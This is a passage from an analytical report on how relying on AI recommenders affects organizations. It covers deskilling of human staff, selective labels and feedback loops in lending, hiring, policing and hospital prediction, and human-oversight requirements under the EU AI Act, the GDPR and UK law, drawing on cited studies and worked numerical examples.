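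He and colleagues did find more rejections of wrong advice, 81.2% versus 70.5%, when they counted the AI as predicting cancer only if its estimate reached 95%. But that rule turns 13 of the scans into AI errors, including cancers that the AI had rated more likely than not. A novice who agreed with the AI that cancer was likely would count as having rejected its advice, so this result is weak evidence of better checking.

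Novices who had AI only during diagnosis also identified a smaller share of cancers than those who never had it, by 8.3 percentage points. Their overall accuracy was still higher because they raised fewer false alarms. Overall accuracy can therefore rise while people become worse at catching the errors that matter most.

These studies differ in what people had to do with the AI's output. The scan software showed which features went with which diagnosis, and a support agent who sends a suggested reply sees how the customer reacts. A programmer who pastes in working code may not learn why it works or how it could fail. Tsipursky offers a similar explanation but notes that the studies didn't test it by comparing these conditions directly. The participants in the cancer experiments were also all beginners, who had more to learn than an expert would from a system that was right 83% of the time.

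Records of voluntary use can overstate how much people learn from AI. Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, studied 52,000 online chess players who could have AI analyze their finished games. Players who did so appeared to improve, but the average gain disappeared once the study accounted for their greater motivation. A company that compares enthusiastic users of its recommender with everyone else could easily credit the recommender with gains that come from motivation.

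### An accounting firm that lost its software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) gives an unusually full account of deskilling at AccComp, a pseudonym for an accounting company in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. Some of its accountants tracked clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, cars and machinery. This was difficult because national tax rules and accounting rules treat depreciation differently. Small differences could build up over several years until they were hard to trace.

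In 2008 AccComp bought software that calculated depreciation and produced reports laid out like the tax office's form. It followed programmed rules and made very few mistakes. The accountants were still legally responsible for the reports, but they gradually stopped examining them. When the tax office had a question, one accountant copied the reply the software suggested.

AccComp had taken some precautions. It chose one accountant to attend outside courses and teach the others, and the software could explain its calculations. But one accountant recalled tuning out during the internal training, and few of the accountants used the explanations. Managers encouraged the others to attend outside courses but didn't require it, and nobody tested their skills because there seemed to be no reason to while the software worked.

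In 2015 AccComp's senior managers replaced its fixed-asset software with a general accounting system that had no functions for fixed assets, because they wanted the whole company on one platform. The accountant who had been teaching the others left soon afterward. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had entered the depreciation differences, which the old software had always entered automatically. Some accountants hadn't known the step existed. The company had to bring in consultants from the old software's vendor to find the missing figures.

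The accountants then relearned the work by reconstructing the old software's calculations, studying tax law and solving example cases together. Training was now compulsory. By mid-2017, after seven years of reliance and about two years without the software, their skills were clearly recovering.

The software had not given bad advice, so the case doesn't show accountants failing to catch a wrong recommendation. But they would probably have missed one, since they no longer checked the reports and some could not say where the numbers came from. The case also mixes forgetting with never learning, because one accountant had long experience doing the work by hand but two others had joined around the time the software arrived.

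The evidence comes from 25 interviews with 16 people, all held after the software was gone, and nobody had measured the accountants' skills beforehand. Managers might exaggerate how much the staff had known to explain what went wrong. But the missing entries and the clients' complaints don't depend on anyone's opinion of their own skill. The vendor's consultants supplied knowledge that AccComp lacked, which supports the objection that outside help can replace an organization's own expertise, but they arrived only after clients had noticed the errors.

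### How individual loss becomes organizational loss

An organization can lose a skill even if no individual forgets anything. If 40 loan officers had learned to assess traders before the recommender was introduced, and a tenth of those remaining quit each year, about 14 would still be there after ten years. The replacements for those who quit would have learned the job with the recommender already in use. A study that followed the same officers over time would miss this loss.

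The agency might also not notice which recruits are learning. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) examined the 2018–2025 records of 10,419 competitive programmers for signs of AI use, such as solving problems at the first attempt. Yao argues that a programmer who uses AI to practice better and one who uses it to avoid practice can produce the same assisted work but differ in skill. The results are consistent with the idea that tests prohibiting AI can reveal this difference.

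Employers may also hire fewer people to train. Catrinescu cites payroll data showing that by June 2026, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to generative AI was 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap. However, the OECD finds that language models explain little of young people's difficulties in the job market, and the European Central Bank attributes weak youth employment in the euro area to a cooling economy. IBM announced that it would triple entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, partly to have enough senior staff later.

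#### A model of junior and senior staff

Catrinescu models what could follow if AI takes over the tasks that juniors used to learn from. The model extends Caosun and Aral's analysis of a single worker, whose skill $S$ changes according to

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \kappa\,[\bar{S}(1-u) - S],$$

where $\bar{S}$ is the worker's potential, $u$ is how intensively the worker uses AI and $\kappa$ is the speed of learning and forgetting. If AI use stays at 60%, skill settles at 40% of potential. Suppose $\kappa$ is 0.5 a year and senior work requires 80% of potential. The worker would then need $\ln(0.6/0.2)/0.5$, or about 2.2 years, of practice without AI to qualify.

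In the model, the number of new seniors depends on how many juniors a firm has, how much they do unaided, and how much work the AI can't yet cover. If a firm keeps 80% of its juniors, they do half their work unaided, and the work the AI can't cover shrinks by half, the firm will produce 20% as many new seniors as before ($0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.2$).

In Catrinescu's main simulation, the firm runs short of seniors in 2032. It loses work equal to 1.5% of its tasks by 2035 and 9% by 2050. Its capacity for work that the AI can't cover shrinks much more, by 41% to 79% over the same period. Managers would therefore get little warning from output.

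The dates depend on the model's assumptions. Catrinescu assumes a speed of AI adoption and has no measurement of how fast vendors learn to cover new work. The model also assumes that juniors become seniors only through unaided practice. The cancer experiments cast some doubt on that, since beginners in them learned from AI, although 25 minutes of training can't show how anyone becomes an expert.

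#### A model of whom a firm keeps in practice

Singh and colleagues model a firm that can let AI do a task alone or keep a worker involved. When the AI functions, it does the task better than the worker, so involving the worker lowers output today but builds skill for when the AI fails. The firm gains less from that skill as the AI becomes more reliable. Raising a worker's unaided output by 20 points gains the firm an average of 2 points per task if the AI fails on 10% of tasks, but only 0.4 if it fails on 2%.

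When workers can't change jobs, the firm in the model gives the most practice to the least skilled, who have the most room to improve. This can reverse when workers are free to leave and firms can't compete on pay. Firms then attract people by offering jobs that build skill, and more skilled workers value these jobs most, so the recruits who most need practice could get the least.

The model probably understates the value of skill for oversight. In the model, a worker takes over whenever the AI fails, which leaves out failures that nobody notices. Skill also helps a loan officer notice that the recommender has failed.

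### What protected practice can do

Protected practice is time in which people do all or part of the work without the AI's answer. The clearest test of a related idea is a school experiment in which Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 1,000 students to practice mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave hints instead of solutions, or without AI. Tsipursky reports that the ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. The hint-giving version raised practice scores by 127% and prevented the later harm, but its users did only about as well on the exam as students who had practiced without AI.

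Employers already use similar measures. Singh and colleagues list AI-free settings, a minimum number of unaided cases before staff get access, and rules that workers record their own judgment first. Shell requires early-career employees to define a problem before they use AI. These examples show that protected practice is feasible, but they don't show how much skill it preserves. Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

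AccComp's experience suggests that practice has to be compulsory. For seven years its accountants mostly ignored the training and explanations available to them, then recovered their skills when they had to do the work themselves. Their recovery also depended on old files and on managers who still understood the subject, which another organization might not have.

In Catrinescu's model, having juniors do without AI some of the work that AI can't cover brings the number of seniors back to within 2% of what the firm needs, but quality is lower while the juniors learn. If each recruit at the lending agency decided 200 files unaided and got 10% of them wrong instead of 5%, the agency would make ten extra errors per recruit. It could avoid most of the harm by having recruits practice on closed cases whose outcomes it knows. These could include files the recommender got wrong, since the cancer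 experiments suggest that people can get better at a task without getting better at catching a machine's mistakes.

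## Missing evidence about the options not chosen

Closed cases with known outcomes make good practice material, but the lending agency has them only for applicants it approved. It never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this gap selective labels, because the label a model learns from ("repaid" or "defaulted") exists only for the options somebody chose. Courts have the same problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that a judge who detains a defendant before trial never finds out whether that person, if released, would have come to court or committed another crime.

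Suppose 300 of the agency's 500 annual errors are approvals that end in default, and 200 are refusals of people who would have repaid. Only the 300 defaults appear in its records. If wrongful refusals rose to 1,200, its default figures would not change. Testing a credit model only on approved applicants therefore misstates its accuracy for all applicants, as research cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* found.

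Retraining on the agency's own records doesn't fill the gap. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example in which a model accepts only one type of applicant, and all the accepted applicants turn out well. Each retraining on those results raises the model's confidence in its rule, up to the maximum its design allows, but adds no information about the type it rejects.

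### The hot stove effect

A bad early result can make the gap in evidence permanent, because people who avoid what failed don't learn when they have underrated an option. They do find out when they have overrated one, because they keep using it. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove lid will avoid cold ones too. It biases people against risky and novel options in particular.

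Suppose one kind of applicant files 200 applications a year with the lending agency. In old records, 14 of the first 20 such applicants repaid (70%). The agency's cutoff is 80%, so the recommender advises refusing them all. But their true repayment rate is 85%, and the first 20 repaid less often by chance. If the agency dealt with 100 kinds of applicant, each with a true rate of 85%, chance alone would put about 17 of them below the cutoff on their first 20 loans.

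Without new approvals, the record stays at 14 of 20 indefinitely, and every year the agency turns away about 170 people who would have repaid. The opposite mistake would be short-lived. If 18 of 20 had repaid but the true repayment rate was 70%, the agency would approve all 200 the next year, about 140 would repay, and the record would fall to 158 of 220, or 72%.

The agency could instead approve 5% of these applicants at random, which would add ten cases a year. The table shows the average result, assuming for simplicity that each loan's outcome is known within a year.

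| Years of random approvals | Repaid, of all loans on record | Repayment rate | Defaults caused by the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 of 20 | 70% | 0 |
| 1 | 22.5 of 30 | 75% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 31 of 40 | 77.5% | 3 |
| 3 | 39.5 of 50 | 79% | 4.5 |
| 4 | 48 of 60 | 80% | 6 |

If the trial goes as expected, the record reaches the 80% cutoff after four years, with six defaults. The chance of reaching it by then is only about 61%, so the agency should decide beforehand what to do if the record falls just short. The opposite error is much less likely. If the true repayment rate were 70%, the 40 loans would produce about 12 defaults on average, and the record would reach the cutoff only about 2% of the time.

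A faster trial that approved 20% at random would produce the same 40 loans and six expected defaults in one year. The advantage of going slowly is that the agency can stop early if the loans go badly.

Denrell shows in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains when people choose a disfavored option less often instead of dropping it. The 5% trial also has this weakness, because correcting an underestimate takes four years, while the agency would correct an overestimate in one.

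### Algorithms that explore

An algorithm can also direct its exploration toward the applicants it knows least about. One common method, the upper confidence bound, scores each option by the best result that the evidence still makes plausible. For a repayment rate $\hat{p}$ estimated from $n$ loans, a simple version is

$$\text{score} = \hat{p} + 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}.$$

With 14 of 20 loans repaid, the score is 0.70 + 0.20 = 0.90, so the agency would approve these applicants despite the poor record. If their true repayment rate were 70%, the bonus would shrink as loans accumulated, and after about 81 loans the score would drop below 0.80 and exploration would stop automatically. But real loans take years to repay, and the agency might approve all 200 applicants before it saw any results. Since 60 of them could default, the agency would need to limit how many it approves.

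*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) tested a more elaborate version on 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their resumes, so the company learned about only the other 5%.

Li and colleagues trained two models on the outcomes of interviews from 2016 and 2017. A conventional model chose the applicants with the best predicted chance of being hired, while an exploring model gave a bonus to applicants with characteristics that were unusual in its data. Each then chose from nearly 40,000 later applications and retrained after every 100.

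| Who chose the interviewees | Share the company would hire | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Conventional model | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring model | 27% | 24.3% |

The hiring rates for the models are estimates, because the company never interviewed many of the applicants the models chose. Li and colleagues inferred those applicants' chances from similar ones whom recruiters had interviewed. This works only if recruiters weren't using important information missing from the data. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, so Li and colleagues could check this by comparing strict recruiters with lenient ones. The applicants whom stricter recruiters chose did no better in interviews than those whom more lenient recruiters chose, which suggests that recruiters had no such information.

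These results support using algorithms more strongly than they support exploration. The exploring model did slightly worse than the conventional one overall, though their estimated hiring rates were about equal by the end. Neither model visibly learned much in 16 months, and each could update only on applicants whom recruiters had also interviewed. "Quality" here means the company's willingness to hire an applicant, and the company's judgment could be mistaken.

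The stronger evidence that exploration helps an organization correct itself comes from a simulation. Li and colleagues gradually raised the quality of one group of applicants until the company would have hired all of them. The exploring model soon started choosing them, while the conventional model took much longer, and the gap was largest for groups the conventional model had rarely chosen before.

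### Feedback loops in policing

A police recommender can produce evidence that seems to confirm its own advice, because officers find crime only where it sends them. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of red and black balls, one color for each of two areas. Each day, the color of a randomly drawn ball determines which area the only officer visits. If the officer finds a crime there, the urn gains another ball of that color, which makes a return visit more likely.

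Suppose the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to the first area and 11% of visits to the second. The second area should get about 52% of the visits, but Ensign and colleagues prove that it eventually gets all of them. If the two rates are equal, the division of visits settles at a level that depends on the initial records and chance, so the model never detects that the areas are the same.

The proof describes the very long run. With rates of 10% and 11%, and ten past incidents in each area, the second area would still receive only about 61% of visits after 67 years if chance played no part. But the loop can be much faster. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland neighborhoods using estimated drug-crime rates and an urn model that gradually dropped old incidents. Over 1,000 days, the model moved toward sending officers only to the neighborhood with more crime, which should have received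 56.7% of the officers.

Evidence that doesn't depend on the recommender weakens the loop. If residents' reports count as much as incidents that officers discover, the formula in *Runaway Feedback Loops* gives the second area 53.6% of visits instead of 100%, close to the correct 52.4%. The system can also discount what officers find in places they visit often, for example by ignoring 90% of the incidents they discover in an area that gets 90% of their visits. In simulations of PredPol, a commercial system, reports alone didn't remove the problem, but the discount brought predictions close to the true rates. Both remedies rely on the assumption that reports and discoveries reflect actual crime, which Ensign and colleagues acknowledge is doubtful.

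The closest thing the lending agency has to a resident's report is a record of how the applicants it refused repaid other lenders. That record exists only while those lenders use a different model from the agency's.

### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Hospitals usually know what happened to every patient, including those their software didn't flag, but when a flagged patient is treated and stays well, they can't tell whether the alert was right. Suppose a model raises 100 alerts, and 60 of those patients would have deteriorated without treatment. If doctors prevent this in 40 of them, only 20 alerts will look correct in the records, so better treatment makes the model seem less accurate.

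*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) measured this distortion in a simulation. When alerts raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, the apparent share of alerts that were right was off by about 65%, and the apparent share of true cases that the model caught was off by about 40%, even though the model's real accuracy hadn't changed. A hospital that trusted these figures might abandon a model that was saving lives.

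Retraining can then damage a model that only appeared to be faulty. In 2023 Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated the use of predictive models in 130,000 critical care admissions at two American hospital systems. According to Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, retraining could make a model worse because the new data included patients saved by its earlier warnings. A model trained on such data may learn to treat the warning signs as harmless. Using one model can also affect others. If a model helps prevent sepsis, it also helps prevent some deaths, which distorts the data for any later model that predicts death.

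This problem already affects tools in use. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes the fourth version of SPARRA, a tool that predicts emergency hospital admissions in Scotland. Family doctors could see the third version's scores and might have acted on them, so the third version may have influenced the data for the fourth.

A harmful model can also look accurate. Suppose a model predicts that patients of a certain kind will die even with surgery, so surgeons stop operating on them. The patients die, and the prediction appears correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* works out when this can happen, and finds that a decline in a model's apparent ability to tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones may be a sign that using it helps. Accuracy measured after adoption is therefore poor evidence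 of benefit or harm unless the hospital also knows how the predictions changed treatment.

### Use, repair and the supply of experts

Even a model that starts with good data becomes outdated. Model drift is the growing mismatch between a trained model and a world that has changed since its training. Gerlach and Lange (2026), in *Fading Memories*, argue that drift makes machine learning a less reliable store of knowledge than older software with fixed rules. Their argument describes a cycle:

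1. The model takes over a task, and the organization loses expertise in it through deskilling and departures.
2. The world changes, and the model's predictions get worse.
3. Somebody has to repair the model by providing new training data, checking whether its variables still matter and working out which predictions are wrong. This takes the expertise that has been declining since the model arrived.
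4. The repaired model goes back into use, and the supply of experts shrinks further.

The cycle can reduce what staff know, and staff who absorb an outdated model's predictions may also come to believe things that are no longer true.

Losing experienced officers would also make selective labels more damaging for the lending agency. Officers who lent to market traders before the agency used the recommender may remember how those loans turned out. Once they leave, the agency has neither records of such loans nor staff who remember them.

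*The AI knowledge trap* (2026), a University of Passau press release about the work, states that it is a theory without new data. Gerlach and Lange combined existing findings from organizational research and computer science, and didn't follow any organization through the cycle. Studies of deskilling give mixed support to the cycle's first step, and repairs could rebuild knowledge if they forced staff to study the task again. The theory may also overstate the contrast with older software, since AccComp's accountants lost much of their knowledge while using a rule-based program that worked well.

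Some repairs also need little expertise. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* compared models over six years of emergency department data. At ranking patients by their chance of admission, a model that was never retrained scored 0.875 and one retrained every six months scored 0.893, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A hospital automatically records whether it admitted each patient, so it can schedule retraining as routine maintenance. But hospitals also need to forecast how many beds patients will need, and the unretrained model's forecasts went from almost exactly right on the training data to off by an average of 7.4 beds a day later.

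In a similar study, *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, the average gap between predicted and actual admission rates was 5.2 percentage points without retraining and 3.1 with weekly retraining.

Gerlach and Lange's cycle is more plausible where outcomes arrive late, or never for some cases, because someone then has to judge what the right answer would have been. This applies to the applicants the agency refused. Retraining every week wouldn't help the agency if none of the new records concerned people it refused.

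### Whether people do any better

People ignored the options they rejected long before AI. *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior* (Meyer and Zwiebel, 2007) models a decision-maker who learns more with each opportunity accepted and loses the accumulated information after a rejection, so past choices affect later ones without any algorithm. Denrell and March's original argument was also about ordinary learning by people and organizations.

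Older statistical methods have similar faults. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol with hot-spot policing, an older method that sends officers to places where crime has clustered. The study used crime records from Baltimore and simulated each method for 300 days in eight settings, varying the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents' reports counted.

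PredPol detected the largest share of crimes on average in seven of the eight settings, and in most settings it also distributed officers most fairly. But its distribution of officers across neighborhoods became more unequal over time in all eight settings. Hot-spot policing became more unequal in six settings when it used the latest month of crimes, and in three when it used a longer history. In this simulation, the newer system was better on average but more prone to feedback. The simulation treated recorded crimes as all the crimes that occurred and assumed that police presence didn't affect crime, so its results are weak evidence of what would happen on the streets. It also compared two statistical methods, neither of which represents officers using their own judgment.

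Human inconsistency may provide some protection that a recommender removes. Denrell and March found that slow, imprecise or forgetful learning weakens the hot stove effect, though it also makes people persist longer with options that really are bad. Suppose ten loan officers share the 200 applicants equally and one of them distrusts the old records. If that officer approves all 20 of their applicants, the agency gets twice as much evidence each year as it would from the 5% trial, whereas it gets none if all ten officers follow the recommender.

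At the company Li and colleagues studied, a recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. Li and colleagues could estimate how their models would perform partly because recruiters had sometimes interviewed the kinds of applicants the models preferred. A company that applied one model uniformly for ten years would have much less evidence for evaluating the model's replacement.

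An algorithm can, however, explore more easily than a committee. A model that explores has a single setting for how much uncertainty counts in an applicant's favor, and changing it affects every decision immediately. A committee would have to persuade each officer to approve loans that look likely to fail, and to accept some blame when those loans fail. An algorithm can also record which approvals were experiments, so that nobody later mistakes them for poor judgment.

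But an organization has to choose to make its algorithm explore. Li and colleagues found no reports of companies hiring with algorithms that explore, and believed that most commercial products were conventional. The surveys they reviewed dated mostly from 2018 to 2020, so practice may have changed. A recommender makes selective labels worse if it replaces a varied group of people with one fixed rule, but could reduce the problem if the organization uses it to run small, deliberate trials.

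### When an organization should not randomize

Approving someone at random gives them an opportunity they would otherwise have missed, but it can still hurt them, since a borrower who defaults may end up with debts and a damaged credit record. Where the law requires a lender to check that each borrower can afford a loan, the lender can't use a lottery to approve people who fail the check. Refusing qualified applicants at random is harder to defend, because it takes away something they would have received. Randomizing bail decisions is even harder to defend, because releasing defendants at random could endanger other people, and detaining them at random would take away their liberty merely to improve a model.

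A hospital could withhold a model's alerts for randomly chosen patients and see how they fare. Ansari and colleagues point out that this would measure the model accurately but could put patients at risk once doctors rely on the alerts. Running the trial before the hospital adopts the model doesn't raise the same ethical problem, because nobody yet knows whether the model helps and random allocation doesn't take away established care.

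*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) presents an exploring algorithm that did nearly as well in simulations as one that could see every outcome. The paper also acknowledges that when the consequences are serious, an organization may be unable to use a policy just to learn from it, and suggests adapting the method to learn from past records instead.

Discrimination law limits exploration too. The most exploratory hiring model in *Hiring as Exploration* used applicants' race, ethnicity and gender, which could count as discriminating on those grounds. When Li and colleagues removed this information, the Black and Hispanic share of interviewees fell from 24% to 14%, still higher than among the interviewees recruiters chose, and the estimated hiring rate fell only slightly. In that case at least, much of the benefit of exploring didn't depend on that information.

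The lending agency has less drastic options than a lottery for full loans. It could randomize only among applicants close to the cutoff, where it has the least reason to prefer one over another. It could also offer trial loans a quarter of the usual size, so six defaults would cost about as much as one and a half on full loans, though repaying a small loan doesn't prove that someone could repay a large one.

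The agency could also assign files to officers at random and let them decide. Applicants already get different answers depending on who reads their file, and random assignment would let the agency learn from those differences without deciding any application by chance. This would provide evidence only about applicants whom some officers would approve and others would refuse, and it requires officers who still disagree with one another and with the recommender.

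## Human oversight in law and in practice

A person who can disagree with an AI's recommendations is often the last safeguard against its mistakes, and some laws require such a person. This safeguard may fail because years of reliance have weakened the person's judgment, but it may also fail because they never saw the relevant facts or because the rules left them nothing to decide.

### What makes oversight meaningful

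Oversight is meaningful when the people doing it have the authority, information, skill and time to change the outcome. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and derive four conditions for effectiveness from that purpose. The overseer must have the power to make a real difference, know enough about the situation, control their own actions and want to do the job properly. An overseer who lacks any one of these is ineffective.

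| Condition | How a loan officer could lack it | Part of the capacity to correct that it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Power to change the outcome | The refusal goes out before the officer can object | Acting |
| Access to the relevant facts | The officer sees a score but no bank statements | Noticing the error and finding out why |
| Self-control | The officer is too exhausted to concentrate | Noticing, and following through on a decision |
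| Fitting intentions | The officer wants a bonus that depends on speed | All of them, since each takes effort |

The match is incomplete because an officer can meet all four conditions by rejecting bad refusals one at a time, even if no one at the agency could design a better way of judging market traders. The conditions also describe an officer at a particular moment, and someone who meets them this year might not in five years.

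Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of the definition because it works by helping overseers meet the other conditions, for example by helping a doctor recognize a wrong diagnosis. They list time pressure as an obstacle because an overseer with only a few seconds may be unable to understand a warning or even press a button.

Some measures help with one condition and hurt another. Making officers explain their decisions may lead them to read files more carefully, but if they have to write a report only when they override the recommender, agreeing becomes easier. Combining roles can also create conflicting goals. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who has to invite the best candidates and also correct the system's unfairness, which may mean inviting people who look weaker on paper.

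On this account, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for the result. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a drone-oversight experiment, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a crash than those with a choice. This finding is about how responsible people felt, so it doesn't show that they would have caught fewer errors.

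### What the European AI Act requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the current text published by the European Commission, covers human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers, the companies that supply these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output in any particular case and stop the system safely. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias.

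Sterz and colleagues find that these provisions cover power, knowledge and self-control, but barely address intentions. They also note that Article 14 calls for help in interpreting a system's output but doesn't mention its input. An officer may understand what a risk score of 80 means without noticing that the model received a trader's income for the wrong months.

Deployers, the organizations that use the systems, have separate duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and give them support. They must also monitor the systems and keep their logs for at least six months.

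None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, as EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service, recalls. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces its text, which sets two new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems used in the areas listed in Annex III, which include hiring and assessing individuals' creditworthiness
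- 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices

Systems already in use get more time to comply. A public lending agency that scores sole traders with an existing recommender would have until 2 August 2030, unless it significantly changed the design earlier. A private lender in the same position would have to comply only if it significantly changed the design, which could give it another reason to keep an old model.

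Neither article requires an organization to test its overseers' skill or keep them in practice. Article 26 arguably creates a continuing duty, because officers who have forgotten how to read a bank statement no longer have the necessary competence. But an agency could try to satisfy it with a certificate from a course the officers took before the recommender was introduced. The duty to monitor concerns the AI system, and six months of logs would be too short to show a decline over five years.

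The 2026 amendments also weakened a more general duty to train staff. Organizations previously had to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support its development, but under the new text they don't have to guarantee any particular level. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the recitals, lawmakers considered the old duty too burdensome, especially for smaller firms.

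*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, argues that the Act assumes a stable relationship between human and machine abilities. It adds that a law can guarantee people the chance to intervene, but not that they can still tell when they should. It recommends that organizations make regular practice without the AI a job requirement, much as pilots practice flying without autopilot. That would fill the gap in the law, although the experiments on skill loss don't yet show how much practice is enough.

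### Data protection law and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorized by law, usually with a right to ask for human intervention. Regulators don't accept a token reviewer as a way around the rule. According to the World Economic Forum piece, they expect a reviewer with the authority to overrule the system and the knowledge to weigh the relevant data.

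The EU's Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA to explain her score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. Otherwise, people could lose the protection of Article 22 simply because one company calculates the score and another refuses the loan.

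Under that reasoning, how much officers actually rely on a score matters as well as their formal authority. Suppose the lending agency's officers weigh each score against the bank statements in the first year, but by the fifth they almost never look at anything but the score. The agency's position under Article 22 may have changed even though its procedure manual hasn't. The judgment doesn't require anyone to keep officers skilled, but it suggests that letting their role become a formality could have legal consequences. A high rate of agreement with the scores wouldn't prove that this had happened, since a careful officer should also agree most of the time with a recommender that is usually right.

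The EU is revising the GDPR. In March 2026, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, reported that a draft from the member states appeared to drop the European Commission's proposed changes to Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, negotiations with the European Parliament come next, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

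### Meaningful involvement in British law

Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

The same law relaxed the older restrictions on automated decisions. An organization can generally fully automate a decision unless it relies on especially sensitive data, such as health records. It must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. An organization whose reviewers approve recommendations without scrutiny is therefore not necessarily breaking the law, but it must still provide these safeguards. Providing them requires someone who can reconsider the case properly, and the statute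 doesn't specify how an organization should maintain that person's skills.

### When overseers catch errors

The most encouraging evidence comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the tool miscalculate some of its inputs, so staff saw incorrect scores without knowing it. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later worked out the correct scores and compared them with what staff did.

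The tool clearly influenced decisions after its introduction. But staff were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. They could judge the case on separate evidence, since they knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records.

A correct score in this study is the one the model would have produced without the fault. The model could still have misjudged the family, and nobody knows what would have happened in many of the cases that staff decided not to investigate. The study shows that experienced people with independent information can resist bad scores. Because it covers the tool's early years, it can't show whether they would still do so after relying on the tool for ten years, or whether recruits who had never worked without it would.

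Radiologists did much worse in a later experiment. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions that seemed to come from an AI system.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

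When the suggestions were right, the three groups performed almost equally well. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as beginners to get the answer right, though they were still wrong more often than not. A hospital that looked only at cases with right suggestions would see no reason to value its most experienced staff. The comparison fits the idea that skill protects against bad advice, but experienced radiologists may differ from beginners in other ways too.

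Some faults in AI recommendations cannot be seen in any single case. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) studied about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. Participants were as likely to follow a recommender that discriminated as one designed to be fair. In interviews, people tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

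An officer who reads one trader's file can't see that the recommender refuses foreign-born traders twice as often as others with similar finances. Finding that pattern requires comparing hundreds of files, which is an analyst's job rather than the officer's. The interviews also suggest that officers may not regard fairness as part of their job, in which case better information wouldn't help.

### The case against relying on oversight

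*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies and argues that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them, since they follow bad advice and override good advice. It argues that the policies therefore make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, because officials can point to the person who is supposed to catch the faults. That person may also be blamed for errors they had little chance of preventing.

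The second criticism can hold even if reviewers do some good. Suppose the lending agency's officers make 600 errors a year without a recommender. A vendor offers one that makes 800, and the agency buys it because it expects officers to correct 300, leaving 500. If they correct only 100, the agency ends up with 700 errors. The officers improved the recommender's decisions, but the agency adopted a system it should have rejected because it counted on them to correct more errors than they did.

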